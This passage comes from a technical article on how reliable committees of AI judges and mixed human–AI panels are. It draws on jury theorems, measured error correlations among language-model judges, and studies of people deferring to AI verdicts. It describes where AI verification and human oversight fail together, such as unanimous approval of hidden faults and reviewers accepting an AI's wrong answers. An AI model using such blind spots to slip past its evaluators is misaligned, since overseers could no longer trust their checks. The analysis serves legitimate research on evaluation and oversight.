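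Correlation alone therefore doesn't stop a committee from becoming reliable. If shared difficulties lower competence on some outputs but never below one half, as in the second population, a large enough committee is still right about every output. *Odds Law* also says that this kind of correlation only slows a committee's improvement as it grows. In the third population, a committee with the same amount of correlation doesn't become reliable, however large it is.

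The formula is still useful as a warning against judging a committee by its size alone. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges reached a majority accuracy of 72%, while a prediction that assumed the judges were independent gave about 94%. But a company has to measure majority accuracy directly to know how accurate its own committee will be.

### When the pool is evenly split

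If exactly half of an unlimited population would judge an output correctly, the margin is zero and no committee size can settle the verdict. As votes are added, the majority keeps switching between the correct and incorrect verdicts, at longer and longer intervals.

As Lago and colleagues note, the verdict of a committee drawn from a fixed list does eventually become certain, but possibly not until the last vote. Suppose 300 of the billing company's 600 evaluators would approve a change, and the company accepts when at least half approve, so the full pool would accept. A committee of 599 leaves out one evaluator at random. If that evaluator would have approved, the committee has 299 approvals out of 599 and rejects the change; otherwise it has 300 and accepts. The committee therefore has a one-half chance of accepting, and the verdict becomes certain only when all 600 vote.

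If 301 of the 600 members of the pool approve, every possible committee of 599 accepts. If all 600 vote and split 300 to 300, the company's rule for ties decides. The verdict is reproducible in both cases, but such an even split gives almost no reason to think it correct.

### Unequal evaluators and the option to abstain

Condorcet's theorem also assumes that all evaluators are equally competent. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) points out that when competence varies, accuracy is not guaranteed to rise steadily with committee size. Suppose one expert is right 90% of the time, and the company adds two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time. If the three judge independently, their majority is right only 79.2% of the time, because the two weaker evaluators can outvote the expert.

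Convergence is more robust. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, credits Owen and colleagues (1989) with proving that a committee of independent evaluators becomes reliable as it grows if their average competence exceeds one half.

Unequal competence can even make a jury more accurate when the average stays the same. *More, better or different?* (2024) describes a theorem that Hoeffding published in 1956 on the best make-up of a jury. Three jurors with competence 0.70 reach a correct majority 78.4% of the time. Jurors with competences of 1, 1 and 0.10 have the same average, but their majority is always correct because the two perfect jurors can outvote the third. The gain comes entirely from the two perfect jurors, so it does not justify adding weak ones.

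When a company draws its committee at random from a large pool, differences in the evaluators' competence average out. Before the draw, each member of the pool is equally likely to fill any given place, so the probability that a vote is correct equals the pool's average competence on that output. The equal-competence version of the theorem then applies, but the company gives up the chance to give its best evaluators' votes more weight.

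If the company knows how competent its evaluators are, it can weight their votes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) credits Nitzan and Paroush with the best rule for independent evaluators, which gives the vote of an evaluator with competence q the weight ln(q/(1 − q)). An evaluator with a competence of 0.90 has a weight of 2.20 and one with 0.60 has a weight of 0.41, so it takes six of the weaker evaluators voting together to outweigh the stronger one. If all evaluators are equally competent, their weights are equal, and *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that a simple majority is then the best possible rule if both verdicts are equally likely beforehand.

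Abstention is a cruder way to shift weight towards better evaluators. Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, studies organisations whose members hold different numbers of votes, and finds that letting members use only some of their votes compares well with letting them transfer votes to others. More participation can make decisions worse. Strnad assumes that all members know exactly how likely they are to be right, so nobody does worse than a coin toss, because a member who expected to be wrong would vote the other way. Strnad acknowledges that this assumption is far too generous for real evaluators, so the failures that remain under it are stronger evidence than the successes.

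Karge's jury theorem lets evaluators learn how good they are. Each one first works through a series of practice tasks and finds out after each whether the answer was right. From this record the evaluator calculates the probability that their own competence exceeds one half, and votes on the real task only if that probability is above a set limit. Let h be the number of practice tasks, qᵢ the competence of evaluator i, and vᵢ the chance that evaluator i votes. If the votes are independent and the sum of (2qᵢ − 1)vᵢ is positive, then

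P(correct majority) ≥ 1 − exp( −(Σ(2qᵢ − 1)vᵢ)² / (2Σ(h(2qᵢ − 1)² + 4)) )

Karge also proves that the probability approaches 1 as the group grows, provided that average competence stays at least some fixed amount above one half and competent evaluators always have some minimum chance of voting.

In Karge's simulations, half the evaluators have a competence of 0.75 and half 0.35. With 19 practice tasks and a limit of 0.50, an evaluator with no prior opinion votes only if it gets at least ten tasks right. About 99% of the stronger evaluators and 9% of the weaker ones pass this test. Average competence is 0.55 in the whole group and about 0.72 among those who vote. Under a normal approximation, a group of 50 has about a 99% chance of a correct majority with abstention and 73% without. The simulations show the same advantage, but it disappears when the limit is so strict that even strong evaluators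 abstain.

The proven bound is much weaker than these figures. For the same 50 evaluators, it guarantees only a 17% chance of a correct majority, and it takes about 1,200 evaluators to guarantee a 99% chance. The number of practice tasks also appears in the denominator, so a long enough practice phase weakens the guarantee even though it sorts the evaluators better.

Karge's limit theorem covers groups whose average competence is already above one half, which would become reliable even without abstention. The finite bound also covers some groups whose average is below one half. For example, if the stronger half had a competence of only 0.60, the average would be 0.475, and a large group in which everyone voted would almost certainly be wrong. After 19 practice tasks, about 81% of the stronger half would vote but still only 9% of the weaker half, so a large group would almost certainly be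 right.

But practice tasks measure how good an evaluator is in general, not on the output in question. Karge assumes independent judgements, which excludes outputs that mislead most evaluators at once, and leaves relaxing this assumption to future work. The 540 engineers who miss the 29 February fault may all have excellent records, in which case they would pass the test, vote with confidence and accept the faulty change.

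## How far AI evaluators share their mistakes

The 540 evaluators that miss the 29 February fault are invented. To find out how often real AI evaluators make mistakes on the same items, researchers give many models the same set, compare their verdicts with reference labels, and record which models got which items wrong. In most of these experiments, they picked the models by hand instead of drawing them from a declared pool.

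### Nine judges and a hundred people

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen, on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. For MNLI and SNLI, the models read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For AlphaNLI, they chose between two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the study treated their most common label as correct.

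| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes of the nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy if judges were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

The majority vote was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than predicted. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.9% or more.

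Most of the benefit came from the first few judges. On MNLI, five of the nine were worth 1.96 effective votes on average, and the other four added only 0.22. Removing any one of six judges made the majority slightly more accurate.

The prediction accounts for how hard each item is, as measured by how much people disagreed about it, so an item that people find easy but models find hard still adds to the shortfall. This is reasonable if the aim is to detect blind spots that models share and people don't.

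### What contested labels do to the estimate

The study deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and this inflates the estimate of shared error. If 49 people choose one label, 48 choose another and 3 choose the third, nine judges that all pick the second label are counted as making nine simultaneous mistakes, although nearly half the people agree with them. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 71% came from the most contested third of the dataset.

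Contested labels explain only part of the result. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth 2.67 effective votes, more than 2.18 but still far below nine. On RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses and the right answer is fixed, they were worth 1.99. The accuracy shortfall there was 6.8 points, so the estimate of about two effective votes is more robust than the 22-point figure.

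In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave items from the same three datasets to 32 models. They compared the share of models choosing each label with the share of people choosing it, instead of treating one label as correct. The models matched the human shares about as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn people would. Li and colleagues estimate that adding any number of models of the same kind would raise that number to at most 4.0 people.

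The same votes counted as only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes when scored as right or wrong, but as 4.2 to 6.5 on a measure of how varied the models' errors were. An effective number of votes therefore means little without a definition of error.

### More accurate models can share more of their errors

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compares small open-weight models, which anyone can download, with models from leading companies. The table gives the results on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench.

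| Committee | Judges | Average accuracy | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| The six leading models and the five small ones | 11 | 78% | 3.83 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from three different companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they failed together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. They were still the best committee in the table, even though they had the fewest effective votes. Choosing evaluators by effective votes alone would favor the five small models, whose majority is wrong more than four times as often.

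*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared up to 349 models and found the same link between accuracy and shared error. It also found that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

Shared wrong answers are especially damaging when there are more than two options. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

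Correlation also affects comparisons between two systems. Ten judges who each examine 100 pairs of responses cast 1,000 votes, but those votes aren't independent. In one RewardBench category, Hossain and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in 79% of repeated samples when they treated the votes as independent, but in only 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

### Why good and bad outputs need separate correlations

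Evaluators can reject a good output together or approve a bad one together, and these shared mistakes need not be equally common. For example, one evaluator may reject a good code change because it misread the code, while every evaluator that reads the code in the usual way can miss a well-hidden fault.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* measured the two separately. Its 28 models approved or rejected 1,557 items in four domains: factual claims shown with evidence, solutions to mathematics problems, short programs, and answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. Each model voted four times on each item, for 174,384 votes in all.

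The study treats each vote as the result of a hidden score that has one part common to all evaluators and one specific to each. The scores are more strongly correlated than the votes. For evaluators who are right 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.60 between scores corresponds to about 0.37 between votes.

For open-weight models from different families, the average correlation between scores was 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones, but some pairs were much more correlated on bad items, especially in the factual and misconception tests. Repeated runs of one model typically had a correlation close to 1, so a majority vote of three runs was hardly better than a single run.

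In a simplified version of this model, where all evaluators are equally competent, the error rate of an unlimited committee is

Φ( −Φ⁻¹(q) / √λ )

where q is competence, λ is the correlation between scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With q = 0.80 and λ = 0.60, one evaluator is wrong 20% of the time and an unlimited committee about 14%. This limit depends on the assumption that the common part is normally distributed, which always leaves some outputs that mislead most of the pool. The real votes were less uniform. Going from 3 models to 25 reduced the combined cost of wrong acceptances and rejections in three domains but increased it in mathematics.

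Unanimous approval can be weaker evidence that an output is good than a vote with one dissenter, if evaluators' votes are more correlated on bad outputs than on good ones. Suppose nine evaluators each approve a good code change with probability 0.80, independently. Of the bad changes, 95% have a visible fault, and each evaluator approves these with probability 0.20. The other 5% have a hidden fault, and each evaluator approves these with probability 0.98.

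| Approvals out of 9 | Chance for a good change | Chance for a bad change | Ratio of good to bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.6% | 1.6% | 4 |
| 6 | 17.6% | 0.26% | 67 |
| 7 | 30.2% | 0.09% | 334 |
| 8 | 30.2% | 0.77% | 39 |
| 9 | 13.4% | 4.2% | 3 |

If half of all submitted changes are bad, a change with eight approvals is good 97.5% of the time, but one with nine is good only 76% of the time. This is because at least one evaluator usually objects to a good change by mistake, while usually none objects to a change with a hidden fault.

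These hidden faults also change the best threshold. Raising the number of required approvals from five to six cuts the share of bad changes accepted only from 6.9% to 5.3%, because nearly all the hidden faults still pass. A company that assumed independent votes would expect a drop from 4.1% to 0.8%. Requiring six approvals also raises the share of good changes rejected from 2% to 8.6%. If accepting a bad change does three times as much harm as rejecting a good one, five approvals is the better rule, but a company that assumed independence would choose six.

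The study chose thresholds using half the items and tested them on the other half, giving the two errors several different relative weights. A simple majority had an average loss of 60.25 on the study's scale. Choosing a threshold to suit the weights, while assuming the evaluators erred independently, reduced the loss to 52.50. Also accounting for the measured correlations reduced it to 50.77, so more than four-fifths of the gain came from considering the weights. A company without enough labelled outputs to estimate correlations can still get most of the benefit if it knows its evaluators' error rates.

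The correlation estimates are also rough. The method cannot estimate a correlation for a model that approves almost everything or rejects almost everything, and about 77% of the estimated correlation matrices needed numerical correction before use.

### Unanimous approval of false claims

Referring close votes to more evaluators does not catch a false claim that every evaluator approves. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured how often this happens by changing a number or a name in true statements and asking three small open-weight models to judge the altered statements from memory. They focused on false claims that GPT-4o, a stronger model, could recognise as false.

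All three judges approved 15.9% of the claims with a false number, 3.13 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. All three approved only 3.1% of the claims with a false name, but that was 18.13 times the expected rate. Because a large multiple can accompany a small absolute risk, a company should look at both.

Zhou and Lin then gave the same judges a trusted reference text for each claim, and they no longer unanimously approved any false claims. This was an easy test, because each false claim differed from its reference by a single detail. On a harder set of 190 false scientific claims, the judges unanimously approved ten when working from memory and none when given the evidence. Their errors were still correlated, at 0.25 when they saw a short extract and 0.11 when they saw the full abstract.

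One way to reduce the number of lookups is to check a reference only for claims that the majority has approved. On the claims about numbers, this cut the share of false claims accepted from 42.7% to zero, with about half as many lookups as checking every claim. Checking only split votes left the share at 20.1%, because it missed unanimous mistakes. But checking only approved claims cannot correct the rejection of a true claim that the judges judged from memory. This policy accepted 58% of the true claims, compared with 100% when the judges had a reference for every claim.

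The reference also has to be relevant to the fault. When a simple search program supplied sentences for the scientific claims, the judges' acceptance of false claims fell from 21% to about 2%, but their acceptance of true ones also fell, from about 60% to about 30%. In another test, where the false claims contradicted themselves, providing a reference about the outside world for every claim raised the judges' acceptance of false ones from 1.3% to 13.8%.

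Zhou and Lin offer a rule that uses a panel's errors on a labelled sample to decide when the panel needs references. The rule has no guarantee, and they did not show that it can identify a trustworthy panel on natural data. It also needs recalibration when the kinds of false claim change.

### Where one extra check can alter a verdict

An extra check has much less effect if it gets only one vote. Replacing one of seven votes can change the total by at most one, so it can reverse a 4–3 decision but not a 5–2 decision, however accurate the new vote is.

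In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) tested such a replacement on 3,241 AI-written programs. Seven AI judges read each program without running it. The extra check ran the first 20% of each program's tests, while the full set determined whether the program was correct. The judges split 4–3 on 16.2% of the programs.

| Method | Share of programs given the extra check | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
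| Majority of seven judges | 0% | 82.44% |
| Check replaces a random judge on 4–3 votes | 16.2% | 84.26% |
| Check replaces a judge from the winning side on 4–3 votes | 16.2% | 85.62% |
| Best single judge | 0% | 87.16% |
| Partial tests alone | 100% | 87.60% |

In one case, four judges rejected a program that used a correct formula to count whole numbers that start or end with 1. The program passed the partial tests, which reversed the verdict. But 370 of the committee's 569 errors occurred on votes that weren't close, where the tests could have no effect.

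The partial tests were more accurate than every version of the committee. They were also faster, taking 49 milliseconds per program, while one judge's vote took 5.72 seconds. Asking seven judges first to avoid running some of the tests would make little sense here. Checking only close votes is useful when the check is slow or expensive and an outside requirement, such as an audit rule, obliges the company to keep its committee.

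Shu also found that replacing a judge with the tests barely changed the effective number of votes, which was 2.57 instead of 2.61, but improved accuracy. The tests helped because they were accurate on close cases, not because their errors were unusually independent. They also never rejected a correct program, because a program that passes the full set of tests always passes part of it. Other checks may lack this advantage.

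### What reduces shared error

Using models from different companies does not ensure that their errors are independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* found no clear difference in error correlation between same-family and cross-family pairs after allowing for capability. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing families under a shared prompt did not restore independence.

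Models of different strength share fewer errors. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the correlation between the errors of a leading model and a small one was only 0.07. But weaker models also make more errors, and the mixed committee of 11 was less accurate than GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset, about response safety, the mixed committee was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

A more selective approach is to replace strong models that duplicate one another. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and swapped at most two for models ranked 15th or lower. The swaps increased the variety of errors by 25% to 56% and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. A company would need labelled outputs to find them.

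Changing the instructions has had mixed results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, rewording the prompt had almost no effect, and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the number of effective votes from 2.18 to 1.94. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, reasoning appeared to lower the correlation between errors among open-weight models but had no clear effect among the leading ones.

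Reweighting the votes does little to correct shared mistakes. All nine judges got the same 51 MNLI items wrong, so no set of weights could have selected the reference label on those items. Across the study's datasets, the stable weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted if the judges erred independently. A method that used the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the committee less accurate on AlphaNLI.

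Weights can still help when some evaluators are much worse than others. According to *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), a plain average lets poor verifiers dominate when quality varies widely. The nine judges were fairly similar on MNLI, with error rates between 28% and 36%, so weighting had less to correct. In either case, taking the median doesn't avoid shared mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 confident errors by one judging model and found that the median of three other AI judges repeated the wrong answer in 82 of them.

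New evidence is more promising because it can correct a mistake that every evaluator would otherwise make. A test suite would catch the billing fault only if it included a test for 29 February. A proof checker can verify each step of a formal proof, but evaluators may still share a mistake about whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

The company may not need to run an expensive check on every output. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proposes using a cheap score to decide when to call a stronger verifier, and reports that calling the verifier on a small fraction of cases performs comparably to calling it on all of them. The method's error limits apply to the average over all cases, so one kind of output could still have a high error rate.

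### Why committees of weak models need a local check

A committee can also build an answer step by step, with some models proposing the next step and others choosing among the proposals. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) study when this lets weak models solve problems they usually fail alone. They prove that generating more proposals is not enough. If a generator proposes ten options equally often and exactly one is bad, even a million proposals give no information about which one it is.

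A local check supplies the missing information about each proposed step. Models generate J proposals for the next step. A critic examines each proposal u times, and a single rejection removes it. Each pair of surviving proposals is then compared using n votes, and the proposal that wins the most comparisons becomes the next step.

Let w be the chance that a proposal is useful and z the chance that one critic call rejects a bad proposal. Let a vote between a useful and a bad proposal be right with probability at least ½ + m. If the critic never rejects a useful proposal and the repeated calls are independent, then

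P(the committee takes a bad step or none) ≤ (1 − w)^J + J²(1 − z)^u exp(−2nm²)

The first term is the chance that no proposal is useful. The second term is an upper bound on the chance that a bad proposal passes the critics and then beats a useful one in a comparison. Its last factor is Hoeffding's bound for a majority of n votes with margin m. If a solution takes at most L steps, its chance of failure is at most L times the bound for one step.

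With w = 0.30, z = 0.20 and 16 proposals, 48 critic calls per proposal bring the bound for one step below 1%, even though each call misses 80% of bad proposals. The bound falls this low only because the critic never rejects a useful proposal. If each call wrongly rejected 1% of useful proposals, the extended bound would be 48 percentage points higher.

A perfectly one-sided critic is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Comparisons with a margin of 0.10 give the same protection without any critic, but the bound then requires about 540 votes on each of up to 120 pairs. The proof does require some positive margin on every pair of one useful and one bad proposal.

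Being able to check a finished answer doesn't necessarily let you tell whether an intermediate step helps. Sunkaraneni and colleagues give the example of finding inputs that make a logical circuit output "true". Testing a complete set of inputs is easy, but deciding whether a partly chosen set can still succeed is as hard as solving the problem. Similarly, a company can test a finished program without knowing whether the first edit brought it closer to working.

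The experiments mostly tested choosing between finished answers. On 500 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a single attempt by GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0%. At least one of eight attempts was correct on 79.0% of the tasks, and a combination of critics and pairwise comparisons selected a correct attempt on 76.4%.

In another test, the researchers kept the proposals from a different model, Qwen3.6-27B, and gave the comparing model access to the code repository. The comparing model's margin rose from 0.04 to 0.09, and the share of tasks solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%. By the 1/m² law, where m is the margin, a committee casting independent votes at the larger margin could be about a fifth as large and equally reliable.

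Better checking can't help when every attempt is wrong. In the main experiment, 89% of the remaining failures were on tasks where all eight attempts were wrong. Doubling the number of attempts to 16 raised the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt only from 79.0% to 79.2%.

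## Committees of humans and AI models

A committee drawn from a pool of people and AI models estimates a blend of two opinions. Let w be the share of people in the pool, p_H the fraction of people who would approve an output, and p_A the fraction of model runs that would. The pool share is then

p = w·p_H + (1 − w)·p_A

Suppose 40% of people and 70% of model runs would approve a code change. If people make up a fraction w of the pool, the share of the pool that would approve is 0.70 − 0.30w, which is above one half only if w is below 2/3. A pool of the billing company's 40 billing engineers would therefore reject the change. Adding 20 model runs splits the pool evenly, and adding a 21st changes the verdict to accept, without any engineer changing their mind.

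The company has to choose w when it declares the pool, because sampling theory does not determine it. If the company adds as many model runs as it can afford, w will be close to zero, because model runs cost much less than engineers.

### Drawing fixed numbers of people and models

In a simple random draw, the number of people on the committee is also a matter of luck. If half the pool is human, about 6% of committees of 15 will have four people or fewer. The company can avoid this by drawing a fixed number from each group, n_H people and n_A model runs. It then calculates each group's vote share and combines the two with the chosen weights:

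p̂ = w·p̂_H + (1 − w)·p̂_A

Here w no longer has to match the make-up of the pool or the committee. Suppose the company wants the human view to count for 80%, and draws 10 engineers and 100 model runs. With the approval rates above, the weighted pool share is 0.46, so the committee should reject. If the company instead counted all 110 votes equally, the engineers would have only 9% of the weight. The expected vote share would be 0.67, and the committee would almost certainly accept.

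Weighting protects the human view, but it also limits what the cheap votes can do. Hoeffding's inequality becomes

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp( −2ε² / (w²/n_H + (1 − w)²/n_A) )

The sum w²/n_H + (1 − w)²/n_A replaces 1/n. This sum stays above w²/n_H however many model runs the company adds, so the guarantee is never better than that of a simple random committee of n_H/w² evaluators, or about 16 evaluators with 10 engineers and a weight of 0.80. The formula requires more than 900 engineers, more than the company has, to settle a pool share of 0.46 with a 1% chance of error.

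The company can also apply the threshold to each group separately and accept an output only if both groups approve. This gives each group a veto, which makes sense when wrongly accepting an output is worse than wrongly rejecting one. But the human group then needs enough members to give a reliable verdict by itself.

### Sending people the cases where the AI is unsure

How much weight human and model votes should get depends on the question. If the company wants to know whether its staff consider a refund policy fair, the answer is the share of human members who say it is, and a model's vote at best predicts that share. If the company wants to know whether the code is correct, the more accurate group should get more weight, but which group is more accurate can vary from one output to the next.

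*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two ways to combine ratings from people and AI models. People and models can both rate every item, or a procedure can send each item to one or the other. If there are only two ratings to combine, one from the AI and one from a group of people, and their weights are fixed, the result always matches the rating with the larger weight and is exactly as accurate as that rating alone.

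Bridgers and colleagues tested the second approach by checking the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Their AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. After discarding badly formatted runs, they took the most common rating as the rater's verdict and the share of runs that gave it as the rater's confidence. This confidence is the vote share of a committee made up of runs of one model. When the confidence was 0.62 or lower, a majority vote of people decided instead.

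| Who decides | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with low AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on sentences where its confidence was low, and they had to rate only 15% of all sentences. The procedure can't correct mistakes the AI makes with high confidence, because no person would check those sentences. The figures imply that such mistakes make up about 125 of the 167 errors left in the best combination.

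The researchers chose the cut-off of 0.62 because it worked well on these same sentences, so new sentences would probably show a smaller gain. Part of the improvement in the last row may also come from practice, because some of the people had taken part in earlier rounds.

### When people follow the AI

Bridgers and colleagues also compared nine forms of AI assistance on the sentences with low confidence. Only one significantly improved individual accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed people the search results and selected quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict.

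The reason is that the evidence helped mainly when the AI had judged a sentence correctly. On those sentences, it raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. On sentences the AI had judged wrongly, people's accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, which is not a significant difference. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing arguments for both verdicts did not help in either case, possibly because people ignored the long texts.

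As individuals gained experience, their unaided accuracy across all the sentences rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a later one. Evidence had been the most effective form of help, but in the later round it no longer improved accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it.

Deference of this kind changes what a mixed committee measures. Suppose again that 40% of engineers judging alone would approve a change. If the engineers first see that most models approve, and half of the engineers adopt that verdict, human approval rises to 70%. The company would then accept the change whatever weight it gave to human votes, so it should collect those votes before it reveals any AI verdict.

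Deference can also make oversight look better than it is. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who conversed with a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on a test of factual knowledge, people who reached the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who didn't, and people who sent none did best. This suggests that people simply gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

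Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers, and the model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. The strategy gives 79% correct answers, better than either alone, without anyone finding a flaw in the model's reasoning. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The reanalysis shows that a team can do better than both its members without being good at catching the model's mistakes. It doesn't prove that people used this strategy, since harder questions probably also led to longer conversations.

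Recchia and colleagues ran an experiment with 106 freelancers, who answered 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, knowing that the model was usually right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Their confidence in the answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. When they found no evidence against the answer, many took that as a sign that it was correct.

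The participants were right 74% of the time, and those who also received research suggestions from GPT-4 were right 73%. The model alone was right on 75% of the questions, so accepting its answers would have worked just as well. In an earlier experiment, described in the extended version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues found that arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

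These were non-experts working on unfamiliar subjects, so engineers who check code in their own field may do better. The difficulty still matters for any committee, because its members are reviewing the AI's answer and the company can't hide it from them. The company could ask them to work out their own answer first and then compare the two, but this takes more of their time.

### Comparing an AI verifier with human judges

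A company that wants to give AI votes more weight may first check how well they match human votes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for judgments of whether AI agents succeeded at tasks on websites. An evaluator has to go through a long series of screenshots to make such a judgment. The paper's Universal Verifier first writes a list of criteria from the task alone. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and decides whether the agent achieved the user's goal.

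The table compares it with two earlier AI verifiers on two sets of human judgements. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

| | 140 tasks, in-house judges | 106 tasks, outside judges |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of Universal Verifier with people | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Agreement of WebJudge with people | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Agreement of WebVoyager with people | 0.31 | 0.13 |
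| Failed tasks the Universal Verifier passes | 1% | 8% |
| Successful tasks the Universal Verifier rejects | 32% | 31% |

Agreement among the outside judges was between 0.53 and 0.57, so Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. But before the judges had seen the verifier's reasoning, their agreement with it was only 0.39, which would put the verifier below the human range.

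The reliability of the verifier's approvals also depends on how often agents succeed. The accuracy figures imply that agents completed about 58% of the in-house tasks but only about 17% of the outside ones. By the human labels, about 1% of the verifier's approvals were therefore wrong on the in-house tasks, compared with roughly a third on the outside ones. Its rejections were less reliable on the in-house tasks, where about three in ten were wrong, than on the outside ones, where fewer than one in ten were. A company that can afford human checks on only some verdicts should estimate how often approvals and rejections are wrong on its own tasks before deciding which to check.

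The outside judges reversed 16.6% of their verdicts after reading the verifier's reasoning, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues attribute this to failures that the judges had missed, which is plausible because a judge can check a claimed failure against the screenshots. But the experiments on assistance show that people also adopt an AI's mistaken verdicts, so their agreement with an AI after seeing its reasoning is not independent evidence that the AI is right.

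### Tasks on which experts disagree

Agreement with people is a weak standard when experts hardly agree among themselves. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals for the same research question, other researchers agreed only 53% of the time.

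We can convert this figure into a margin. If a fraction p of a pool prefers the first proposal, two randomly drawn members agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2m²

where m is the distance of p from one half. An agreement rate of 53% corresponds to a typical margin of about 0.12, at which Hoeffding's formula requires 154 experts for a 1% error. The true margin may be smaller still, since 53% is hardly distinguishable from chance.

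Discussion alone did not help, as overall agreement was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only on the 65 of 353 comparisons in which the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. Baig and colleagues built their test from similarly confident judgements, keeping 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals.

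The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and nearly all the others had scores statistically indistinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they are among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so the ranking is unreliable. But stronger general ability has not brought a matching improvement on this task.

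Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. On those 18 pairs, models in general gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although they were instructed not to. Their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when Baig and colleagues removed the question.

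Adding models that vote at random also makes a committee less reliable. Suppose 77% of experts would choose the better of two proposals, while models choose at random. If experts make up a tenth of the pool, the margin shrinks from 0.27 to 0.027, and the committee needed for a 1% error rate grows from 32 evaluators to about 3,200. In general, if experts make up a fraction w of the pool, adding such models multiplies the margin by w and the required committee size by 1/w².

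A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models could not search the web. The researchers and the models might both do better with more time and information. The scores measure agreement between quick opinions, and nobody has carried out the proposed research to find out which were right.

### Whether it matters who produced the output

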